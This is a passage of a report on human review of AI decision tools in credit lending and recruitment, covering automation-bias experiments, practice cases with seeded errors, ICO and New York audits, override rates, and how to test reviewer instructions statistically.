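The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on the experiments in which experiencing failures reduced it. These findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people followed wrong advice after every kind of training. But that doesn't explain why the size of the bias varies so much between experiments.

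Some of the worst results came from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 medical students in their last two years were asked to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. Each list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. For three patients the software gave no alerts, for three it flagged the unsafe medicine, and for three it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one.

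The students were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check them against the built-in drug reference. The instruction video showed alerts working correctly. Without alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine 49% of the time. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, and incorrect alerts raised it to 78%. After a false alarm, students also left out the safe medicine 64% of the time. Interruptions and longer medicine lists made no significant difference to these errors.

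The table compares people in the four experiments who had heard a warning but had not practised with failures.

| Experiment | Followed wrong advice | Missed what the aid had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, "must check" group | 55% | 31% (average of all groups) |
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% (both groups) | 80% the first time, 22% the second |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 20% | Not tested |
| Lyell and colleagues | 64% | 78% |

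The warnings were much alike, so they can't explain a range from 20% to 74%. One likely reason for the range is that participants differed in how well they could do the task themselves. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test in diagnosing faults without the aid. The medical students missed half of the unsafe medicines when they had no alerts, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. An instruction to double-check is of little use to someone who can't recognize a correct answer. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a bank should make sure its officers can work out an irregular income by hand before it trains them to catch the tool's mistakes.

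### A set of practice cases

Training with deliberate AI errors has recently gained support in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot. But a recommendation and a pilot are weak evidence. The closest test with a modern model is still the traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues. Short lessons with feedback raised accuracy in that experiment, but similar lessons did not help with exam questions.

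A developer is well placed to supply practice cases because it has the tool, the error log and files from several banks. It could use anonymised files or invent applicants, as long as it runs every file through the actual tool so the mistakes are real. Each case also needs an answer supported by the information in the file. If a sound borrower lost their job a year after approval, marking the officer wrong for approving the loan would not teach them to spot the tool's mistakes. For refusals, the developer can reuse files from its test with corrected incomes.

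Deciding how many errors to include is harder. At the tool's real error rate of 5%, a set of 40 files would contain two errors, which is too few to learn from. But a set full of errors can teach officers to overrule the tool too often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which users' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the AI was performing within the expected range. Neither spacecraft experiment measured how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so the training may have made them do so more often, despite its reported benefits.

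A practice set with the wrong mix of files can also teach officers to misread a warning sign. The sign described earlier appears in 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 30% of all recommendations in the practice set are wrong, 63% of those with the sign are wrong, so officers would learn to overrule the tool whenever they see it. That is correct for the practice set, but in normal work only 17% of the recommendations with the sign are wrong.

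The solution is to keep the real proportion of errors among the files that share a sign, even if the set as a whole contains more errors than usual. For the loan tool, a third of refusals with an irregular-income warning are wrong, as are about a sixth of approvals with nothing in the file to confirm the applicant's job. A set of 40 files might look like this:

| Files | What the officer sees | Right answers |
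|---|---|---|
| 4 | The income the tool used does not match the payslips | Report all 4 |
| 9 | A refusal with an irregular-income warning | Approve 3, keep 6 |
| 3 | A refusal with irregular payslips, but no warning on the screen | Approve 1, keep 2 |
| 6 | An approval with nothing in the file to confirm the job | Refuse 1 after phoning the employer, keep 5 |
| 4 | A letter that the tool did not read | Change 2, keep 2 |
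| 14 | Nothing unusual | Keep all 14 |

The set includes three files without a warning because of the finding by Bahner and colleagues. Officers who practise only on files with a warning may learn to handle warnings well but never look for irregular payslips on their own. The developer should also tell officers that the set contains 11 errors in 40 files, while in normal work they can expect about two.

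After each file, the screen should show the right answer and the evidence for it. In the spacecraft simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon knew they had made a mistake. Loan officers seldom get such feedback at work. The feedback should cover groundless overrides as well as missed errors, since an officer who approves all nine applicants with an irregular-income warning catches the model's three errors but wrongly overrides it on the other six.

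The set takes about four and a half hours, at 12 minutes for each of the 22 files that need a full review. A bank could spread this over a few weeks. It shouldn't use the result to grade individual officers, because 11 errors are too few to estimate one officer's catch rate precisely. An officer who catches six could easily have a true rate of 30% or 75%.

### Repeating the practice after an update

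An update can make good training harmful. Suppose a new version of the loan tool estimates irregular incomes much better, and the irregular-income condition now fits only 3 wrong refusals per 1,000 instead of 30, but still fits 60 right ones. Officers who keep following their training would spend nearly 13 hours on these 63 files, at 12 minutes each. At their earlier rates, they would correct two or three of the wrong refusals but overturn three of the right ones. Since a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as a lost good customer, the bank would be better off if they stopped following the training.

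Before releasing an update, the developer should run the new version on the whole practice set and on a fresh sample of files. It should then remove mistakes the tool no longer makes from the practice set and recheck the proportion of errors for each warning sign. If the fresh sample reveals a new kind of mistake, officers need new practice cases, because practice with one kind of failure did not carry over to another in the spacecraft experiments. The developer should also tell officers which old mistakes it has fixed. If the pattern of errors hasn't changed, officers don't need new training, even after a large software update.

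It is less clear how often officers should practise when the tool stays the same. The benefit of one early failure lasted through a two-hour session, but officers use a loan tool for years. Until someone measures how quickly the effect fades, a few new practice files every three months is a reasonable guess, with more for officers who rarely see real errors.

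## Review in practice at lenders and employers

Even when a loan officer has done well on the practice cases, the bank, not the developer, controls how many files the officer receives each day, what earns a bonus and who may overrule the tool. Most field evidence on how guidance works under these conditions comes from hiring, and little of it measures whether reviewers catch errors.

### What suppliers told recruiters

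Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that volunteered and that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. The tools searched for candidates, scored CVs and written answers, or assessed people through games and video interviews. The auditors read policies and system documents and interviewed staff, but they did not test how often recruiters noticed a wrong score. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that the ICO made 296 recommendations, and that the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

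Most suppliers had tested their tool's accuracy before launch and repeated the tests later. One had done no planned testing and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". However, the tool graded only very limited parts of an application, and recruiting managers were clearly told in training that the grades were only indicative. Recruiters also changed inaccurate grades, and the AI learned from the changes. The ICO said that better than random would usually not be enough if an AI made decisions without a person.

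That arrangement depends heavily on a general warning, "indicative only", which doesn't identify which grades are wrong. A recruiter could easily improve on a tool that is wrong 45% of the time, because at that error rate review reduces errors whenever the catch rate is more than 1.2 times the false override rate. But a recruiter who has to rework nearly half the grades gets little benefit from the tool.

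Most suppliers also had people check at least some outputs. In formal reviews, staff had learned what to check, how to record a problem and what to do about it. Informal reviewers typically had no training, and their reviews were neither consistent nor thorough. The ICO recommended that suppliers write down when a person may override the algorithm and how managers will check the reviews.

One supplier of a candidate search tool did not review the tool's suggestions. It relied on recruiters to report unsuitable candidates, but it had not made this clear or given them a way to do it. A paragraph in the instructions and a "report" button would have solved most of that problem. Some suppliers of grading tools did much better. They reviewed a random sample of grades, examined the grades that recruiters had changed, and tracked the number of changes.

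### What employers did with the scores

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO then turned to employers, and more than 30 described their use of automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Participation was again voluntary, and this was not an audit, so the employers may have been more careful than average.

Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence suggesting that the tools often made the decisions in practice. Managers concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers.

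In one case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates first, perhaps looks at some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject the candidates.

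This is close to a field example of an instruction to "review everything", which the manager did not follow. The ICO uses its case studies as illustrations, so this one doesn't show how common the behaviour is. It also doesn't specify whether the employer or the supplier wrote the training. But it is easy to see why the manager didn't follow the instruction, given how long a full review can take. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At six minutes each, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The ICO found that employers use such tools partly to save time on jobs that attract many applicants.

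Reading only the green candidates also limits which errors a manager can catch. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 300 suitable applicants red and 100 unsuitable ones green. A manager who studies the green group carefully and corrects 60 errors has caught 60% of the errors in that group but only 15% of all 400, and the review does not help the 300 applicants who were wrongly rejected.

A supplier's instructions can't make up for a shortage of 1,000 hours of review time. But the supplier can state how long a proper review takes, so that the employer knows before buying whether it can provide one. The supplier can also explain the employer's choice under UK law. The ICO says that an employer must either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that it is making automated decisions and apply the legal safeguards for them. With the second option, the employer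 at least no longer relies on reviews that don't happen.

The ICO expects developers to reconsider how they design and market these tools, and suggests they may need to write new guidance for customers. Marketing matters because an employer reads it before the manual. If a developer advertises a 90% cut in screening time but its manual calls for a full review of every applicant, the employer can't follow the manual and save that much time. According to the ICO's *Next steps*, 16 employers have confirmed they will act on its recommendations, though the ICO has published no results yet.

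### New York's audits cover the tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor examine their automated hiring and promotion tools every year, but the audits do not test the people who use the tools. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the audit must at least calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. The law doesn't require any particular action if the results look bad, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

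The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

An audit's ratio can be far from what happens to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. If recruiters open only the 20 highest-scoring applications, and 15 of those are from men, a woman's application is one third as likely as a man's to be read by a person, and the audit would not show this. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 of these audits and criticised them for using measures that don't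 represent how employers use the tools. They also argue that auditing a tool in isolation is incomplete, because hiring involves human decision-makers and often several connected tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the narrower term "disparate impact" audits, since they measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs to know how its recruiters use a score before it can tell whether it needs an audit, but the audit doesn't examine this use. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have a lot of freedom in judging whether they need one.

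In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports, the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. None concerned human review, because the law sets no standard for it.

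The department has agreed to use more interviews and tool demonstrations, which might reveal something about how recruiters work with the tools. For now, a supplier should not present a good bias audit to customers as evidence that human oversight of its tool is effective.

### When better AI reduces effort

A good AI, like a heavy workload, can lead recruiters to stop checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves. A very good AI can therefore lead to worse final decisions than a weaker one that keeps people attentive.

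A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if reviewers relax. Suppose a hiring tool is wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants. Recruiters know this, so they study every file. They correct 80% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct recommendations, which leaves 48 wrong decisions. A better tool is wrong about only 100 applicants, but the recruiters relax and accept every recommendation, so all 100 errors remain. If the tool improves until it is wrong about only 40, accepting everything produces fewer wrong decisions than careful review of the first tool did. Less effort is therefore a problem mainly when the tool is accurate enough to make people relax but not yet accurate enough to use without review.

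Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs, and gave a random subset of them recommendations from an algorithm. According to a summary by Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, the job was in software engineering, and recruiters given a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, explains that the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills. This gave the experiment a correct answer to compare their judgments with, which real hiring seldom has.

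Accounts differ on how the quality of AI affects recruiters' decisions. Collins quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with low-quality AI or none. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, give a narrower summary, that experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, and that with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. If the narrower account is right, a company can't assume that its senior staff will be the ones to stay alert.

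The experiment varied the AI rather than the instructions, so it doesn't show whether guidance could have kept recruiters attentive. But reviewers told to be constantly vigilant are unlikely to stay that way when the tool's record makes vigilance seem unnecessary, which is another reason for instructions to name a few specific errors instead.

Inattention matters more if the AI's errors all favour the same group. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied people who screened job candidates with recommendations from a racially biased AI. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), participants chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but with it they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

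The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the AI's recommendations far less. Differences in the tasks, the participants or the strength of the recommendations might explain the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that its own customers will rely on AI as much as the participants in any one study did.

### Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

A much larger study comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency whose recruiters contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, its system has shown recruiters an optional list of 100 recommended candidates for each job before they search the database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works at Jobindex, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of them.

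The study measured gender balance. The figures below are a woman's chance of being contacted divided by a man's, among everyone with an available CV, so 1 means equal chances.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, if recruiters had simply contacted them | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
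| of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list departed from its order and chose a more evenly balanced group than its top recommendations. Their own searches were more balanced still. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI produced the fairest results.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.79 is better evidence for human review than the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and, by a rough calculation from the published averages, about 0.68 where they didn't. The two sets of jobs therefore probably differed from the start, which could explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The paper also reports that gap as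 0.063 in one place, but its averages differ by 0.041, which leaves some doubt about the significance test.

A gender-balanced list isn't necessarily accurate, because the comparison group is everyone with a CV online, not everyone qualified for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired. The nearest measure of quality is whether the people contacted responded positively, and about 15% did. Jobs with a better gender balance had very slightly more positive responses, so there was no sign that balance led to less suitable candidates.

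Kaya and Bogers mention no guidance on the recommender's weaknesses. The instructions they describe come from the employer, Jobindex, which tells recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people for each job and, in busy periods, to spend less time on each one. They think this may explain why the balance varied so much from month to month. When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 among the candidates who appeared on their screens to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted, which seems to fit the idea that attention helps. Only 2.7% of the variation in balance came from differences between recruiters, so Jobindex would probably gain more from changing the time recruiters have or the search system they share than from looking for better recruiters.

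### Who may overrule a credit decision

A bank may also divide the work so that nobody who sees an error can correct it. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes a traffic-light system that many banks use. Green means approval and red means refusal, and the bank may act on either immediately. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and decides.

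The front-desk staff meet the customers and can see the credit scores, but when the result is clear, they have no authority to decide the case. The analysts have that authority but mainly receive the yellow cases. Outside information is therefore most likely to reach someone who can't act on it.

Reviewers do sometimes make exceptions. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who did not seem eligible for a mortgage. The adviser spoke to a caseworker, who found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually. Human review is supposed to achieve this, but here it depended on the adviser thinking to ask and the caseworker being willing to help, so another couple in the same position might have been refused.

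If a bank used the fictional loan tool in this way, much of the developer's guidance would have no effect. Suppose 150 of 1,000 files go to analysts, and these contain 20 of the tool's 50 errors. The analysts could correct at most 40% of the errors, and if they caught 60% of those they saw, they would correct 12, or 24%. The instruction to check bank statements when the tool refuses someone with an irregular income would not help with clear refusals, because the bank would already have sent the letter. Before addressing instructions to "the loan officer", the developer needs to ask each bank who sees a refusal before it becomes final and who can reverse it.

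Some of the employees interviewed also did not know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI, or what the system's limits were. Better text could help to inform them. HIIG warns that such staff may either accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. It recommends regular training and clearer internal communication, but it did not measure errors or test either remedy.

Most of the systems in the study apply fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI is not yet common in credit assessment. This limits how far the findings apply to tools that learn from data, but many failures of fixed rules should be easy to describe. If a rule counts only current salary, its developer knows in advance that it will misjudge someone on parental leave and can tell front-desk staff to send such cases to an analyst, though the bank still has to let them do so.

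### Why override rates mislead

Banks and employers that want to know whether review is working often have one number to hand, the share of recommendations that people change. Some of the suppliers in the ICO's audits tracked it. With *e*, *c* and *f* again as the model's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate,

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The rate counts both corrected errors and groundless overrides, so very different reviewers can have the same rate. The examples in the table are invented and assume 1,000 recommendations.

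| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Of these, right | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a very accurate tool | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Inattentive, with a less accurate tool | 50 | 9 | 1 | 57 |
| Well informed | 50 | 39 | 36 | 17 |
| The officer from the first example | 50 | 39 | 20 | 49 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 39 | 2 | 85 |

A reviewer with an override rate of 0.9% could be excellent or could be doing slight harm. At a rate of 3.9%, review could remove two thirds of the errors or increase them by 70%. A manager who sets a target, such as "override at least 3%", may only get extra overrides made at random.

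The override rate becomes informative when the developer has a separate estimate of the tool's error rate. Officers must override the tool to correct an error, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and officers change 0.9% of its recommendations, they catch at most 18% of the errors. If they change 12%, they make 120 overrides per 1,000 files but have only 50 errors to correct, so at least 70 of the overrides must be wrong. A very low or very high override rate can therefore prove that review is failing, but review may also be failing at a moderate rate.

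A falling override rate is also ambiguous. It may mean that the tool has improved, that officers have become careless, or that the developer has trained the tool on the officers' past overrides. In the last case, the tool may just reproduce the officers' judgments, including their mistakes. The supplier whose AI learned from the grades that recruiters changed could see fewer changes without its grades getting any better.

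Overrides can also add bias, even if every one of them is correct. Suppose the loan tool refuses 100 people from each of two districts, and ten refusals in each district are wrong. Officers know the employers in one district well and correct all ten of its errors, but only four in the other. Wrong refusals fall from 20 to six, but all six are in the other district. If officers know one district better because they live there, or find some applicants easier to sympathise with, more discretion will widen the gap. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason for concern, since professionals' own preferences affected their choices as strongly with an AI as without one.

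The bank should therefore count overrides separately for each group of applicants, for refusals and approvals, and for each written instruction. In the developer's trial of the irregular-income instruction, officers approved 30 of 90 marked refusals. If a bank's officers approve two of 90, they are probably not using the instruction, and if they approve 80, they are probably approving people without checking the bank statements. The overall override rate would not show either result.

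### What the developer can fix

Some of these failures come from missing or badly addressed text, and others would survive perfect instructions. Most need something from both companies.

| Failure | What the developer can write | What only the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters don't know that they are supposed to report bad suggestions | State who should report what, and where | Give staff time to report |
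| Managers glance at low scores and reject | State how long a proper review takes, and that a low score alone is not a reason to reject | Provide the hours, or treat the rejections as automated decisions |
| Bank staff don't know what kind of system they use | Explain in a few lines what it reads and where it fails | Pass the explanation on to front-desk staff as well as analysts |
| The person who knows the customer can't change a refusal | List the facts that should send a file to an analyst | Create that route and let the analyst reverse a refusal |
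| Reviewers relax because the tool is usually right | Replace "check everything" with a few specific checks | Stop rewarding speed alone |
| Staff put the employer's policy before the supplier's guidance | Draft an override rule for the employer's policy | Adopt the rule and support people who use it |

The factors in the last column have the larger effect in most of these cases. This is a problem for a developer that has presented human review as a safeguard. The developer usually can't tell whether the deployer's reviewers have the training and authority that the AI Act requires, but before the sale it can ask how many cases each reviewer will handle, which cases they will see, and which decisions they may change.

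The developer should use a bank's answers to change the tool as well as the instructions. If a bank replies that nobody will look at clear refusals, the developer should remove the refusal checks from that bank's instructions and tell the bank that wrong refusals will stand. The developer then has a stronger reason to make the tool withhold its recommendation when an applicant's payslips are irregular, because no officer at that bank will notice.

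## Testing the instructions before release and in use

Once the developer knows who at a bank will see which files, it can finish the instructions for loan officers. It still has to test whether officers decide better with them, because several steps in the one-page procedure rest on judgement, and sensible-looking warnings have often failed in experiments. A small usability test can reveal sentences that officers misread, but measuring the effect on their decisions requires a much larger comparison.

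### Watching a few officers use the text

Makers of medical devices already test whether people can use their products safely. Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, a manufacturer identifies the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, tests early designs, and then evaluates the finished design in those situations. The FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients. Participants should resemble the real users, receive the real instructions and training, and work in realistic conditions. Observers watch them do the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, then ask them what led to each mistake they made.

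The developer of the loan tool could do the same with 15 loan officers and a dozen files. It might find that four of them count a tax refund as income when they average the bank statements, and then rewrite the sentence that explains the averaging. Several of the files need to contain wrong recommendations, because an officer who accepts every recommendation is right on 95% of ordinary files and would otherwise look competent.

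Fifteen people are enough to expose common problems. A misreading that affects one officer in five has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and one that affects one in ten has a 79% chance. But even if all 15 complete a task correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. Testers would also need a second group working without the instructions to learn whether the instructions helped.

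### Comparing officers with and without the text

To test the new page properly, the developer recruits officers from several pilot banks and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group gets the ordinary manual, and the other also gets the new page. Both work with the same files, recommendations, screens and time limits. Testing the same officers before and after they read the page would be a poor substitute, because practice alone could improve the second score. If officers who sit together are likely to share the page, the developer should assign whole branches to the groups rather than individual officers.

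The officers should also receive the page the same way they would at work, because a test that starts five minutes after they read it will probably make the page seem more effective than it is.

A quiz about the tool's limits can't replace a test of reviewers' decisions. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias, but did not improve their decisions on average. Recognising bad advice and correcting it turned out to be separate skills. Feedback on past decisions improved both skills.

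The developer should therefore measure the catch rate, the false override rate and the time per file, and count each kind of error separately. Here are invented results for a test in which each group reviewed 100 wrong recommendations and 1,200 right ones.

| | Manual only | Manual and new page |
|---|---|---|
| Misread incomes caught | 24 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Wrong refusals of irregular earners caught | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
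| Errors revealed by an unread letter caught | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Errors the page does not mention caught | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All errors caught | 50 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Right recommendations wrongly changed | 24 of 1,200 | 36 of 1,200 |
| Average time per file | 6.0 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The page appears to work for the two errors it describes best. It doesn't help with unread letters, so the developer should rewrite that instruction or drop it. The fall from six to two in the fourth row could mean officers stopped looking for anything the page doesn't mention, but ten errors are too few to tell.

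On balance, the page may not have helped. In ordinary work the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If the mix of errors is the same as in the test, officers with only the manual would miss 25 and introduce 19 new ones, leaving 44 wrong decisions. Officers with the page would miss 16 or 17 and introduce 28 or 29, leaving 45, and they would need 20 more hours. A developer that reported only the rise in the catch rate from 50% to 67% would overstate the page's benefit.

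But chance could explain the extra false overrides. The data are consistent with anything from 2 fewer to 21 more per 1,000 recommendations, so the page could be clearly useful or clearly harmful. A test large enough to measure the catch rate may be too small to answer the more important question of whether the page helps or harms overall.

### How many files the test needs

If officers catch 35 of 50 errors, the measured catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Comparing two groups takes more errors, because both rates are uncertain. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the catch rates the developer expects without and with the page, and *p* their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

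*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 50% to 70%, *n*, the number of times an officer sees a wrong recommendation, is about 93. If the developer uses ordinary files and the tool is wrong in 2% of them, each group has to judge about 4,650 files to see 93 errors, which takes 465 hours at six minutes per file. At the loan tool's 5% error rate, each group has to judge 1,860 files, which takes 186 hours.

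Developers can shorten the test with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones. With 93 seeded errors and 93 right recommendations, each group would finish in under 19 hours, but the test would give very little information about false overrides. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the false override rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 right recommendations per group. Adding the 93 errors brings the total to about 1,230 files and 123 hours. Seeding therefore saves only about a third of the work for this tool, though it saves nearly three quarters for a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

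These figures assume that every judgement is independent. Officers who each judge many files raise the requirement, since one careless officer who misses ten errors is weaker evidence than ten officers who miss one each. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of errors each officer faces and *ρ* measures how alike one officer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different officers' results) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.1, which a developer would have to check in a pilot.

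| Errors each officer faces | Multiplier | Errors needed per group | Officers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 93 | 93 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 131 | 27 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 177 | 18 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 270 | 14 |

Raising the errors per officer from 10 to 20 saves only four officers per group but adds about 90 errors. Ten is probably better for banks that can spare the staff.

The test should also include a variety of errors. If eighteen officers all see the same ten wrong recommendations, they have 180 chances to catch an error, but the test covers only ten errors. If the page happens to suit three of those errors unusually well, the result won't carry over to other files. The developer can avoid this by preparing several sets of files and using each set equally often in both groups.

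### Why seeded errors can mislead

Seeding also makes errors more common than they are in ordinary work, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage screening task. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

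Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) found a similar effect among specialists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough for cancer to stay rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Some of the gap may come from people taking extra care when they know they are in a study, but that is also a problem when testing instructions.

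The effect may be smaller for loan files than for X-rays when officers do the same check on every file, such as comparing the income with the payslips. It could be large for checks that depend on an officer noticing something odd. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that rarity mostly makes people less willing to report a target, which would also reduce false alarms. A test full of seeded errors may therefore overstate both the catch rate and the false override rate. The difference between the two groups is safer to rely on than either group's score, although it too might change when errors are rare.

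The best remedy is to seed errors slowly during real work. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. A bank could add one invented application with a wrong recommendation to every 100 real ones, which would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 6%. Collecting 93 seeded errors would then take 9,300 real applications, or a little over nine weeks at 1,000 a week.

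Before seeding errors, the bank must arrange for someone to answer the phone as any invented employer, because the procedure asks officers to call some employers. It must also arrange to intercept decisions on seeded files before they reach a credit register. Officers should know that the bank seeds errors, but not which files contain them. If they think a seeded file could cost them a bonus, they may start overriding anything unusual.

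### Checking the text after release

After release, the bank can't tell from override rates alone whether review is working, so it also needs to look for errors that officers missed. It can have a second person recheck every override and a random sample of accepted recommendations.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and officers catch 70% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations. They would change 54 recommendations, 35 of which were wrong, and accept 946, 15 of which were wrong. A recheck of 200 accepted files would find about three errors. The total number missed could then be anywhere from about 5 to 41, which puts the catch rate between 46% and 88%. One bank learns little from such a sample. A developer that collects the same figures from fifty banks has 10,000 rechecked files and can estimate the average catch rate much more precisely, though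 it may still be unable to tell which banks are doing badly.

An update to the tool can make an old test result irrelevant. If only the tool's error rate has changed, the developer can put the new rate into the earlier formula to see whether review still helps, without running a new trial. If the kinds of error have also changed, the developer needs new seeded files and a new comparison.

### A trial across banks

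A stronger test would give the new page to some banks and not to others, then follow ordinary work for several months. The results would reflect conditions the developer can't control, such as managers who never hand out the page. None of the experiments and field studies discussed so far assigned a developer's real instructions at random to different deployers. They tested short texts on volunteers or observed workplaces as they were, so they don't show how much such instructions change decisions in ordinary work.

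Such a trial looks feasible for a developer with enough customers. If each bank contributes 20 seeded errors and *ρ* between banks is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the developer needs about 180 errors, or ten banks, in each group to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. Measuring false overrides would again take many more files, but the banks can use files from their ordinary work if they recheck a sample.

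Every bank would have to get the full instructions for use because they contain legally required information, so the trial would compare ways of presenting them, for example with and without the one-page version for officers. A developer that already releases updates in stages could send the one-page version to a randomly chosen half of its banks first and to the rest three months later.

### Checking compliance by checklist or by experiment

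Regulators also need a way to tell whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods to fall between a simple checklist and an experiment. Their sample checklist items follow Article 14 closely. For example, an auditor would confirm that the reviewer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much and has had adequate training, and that a stop button exists.

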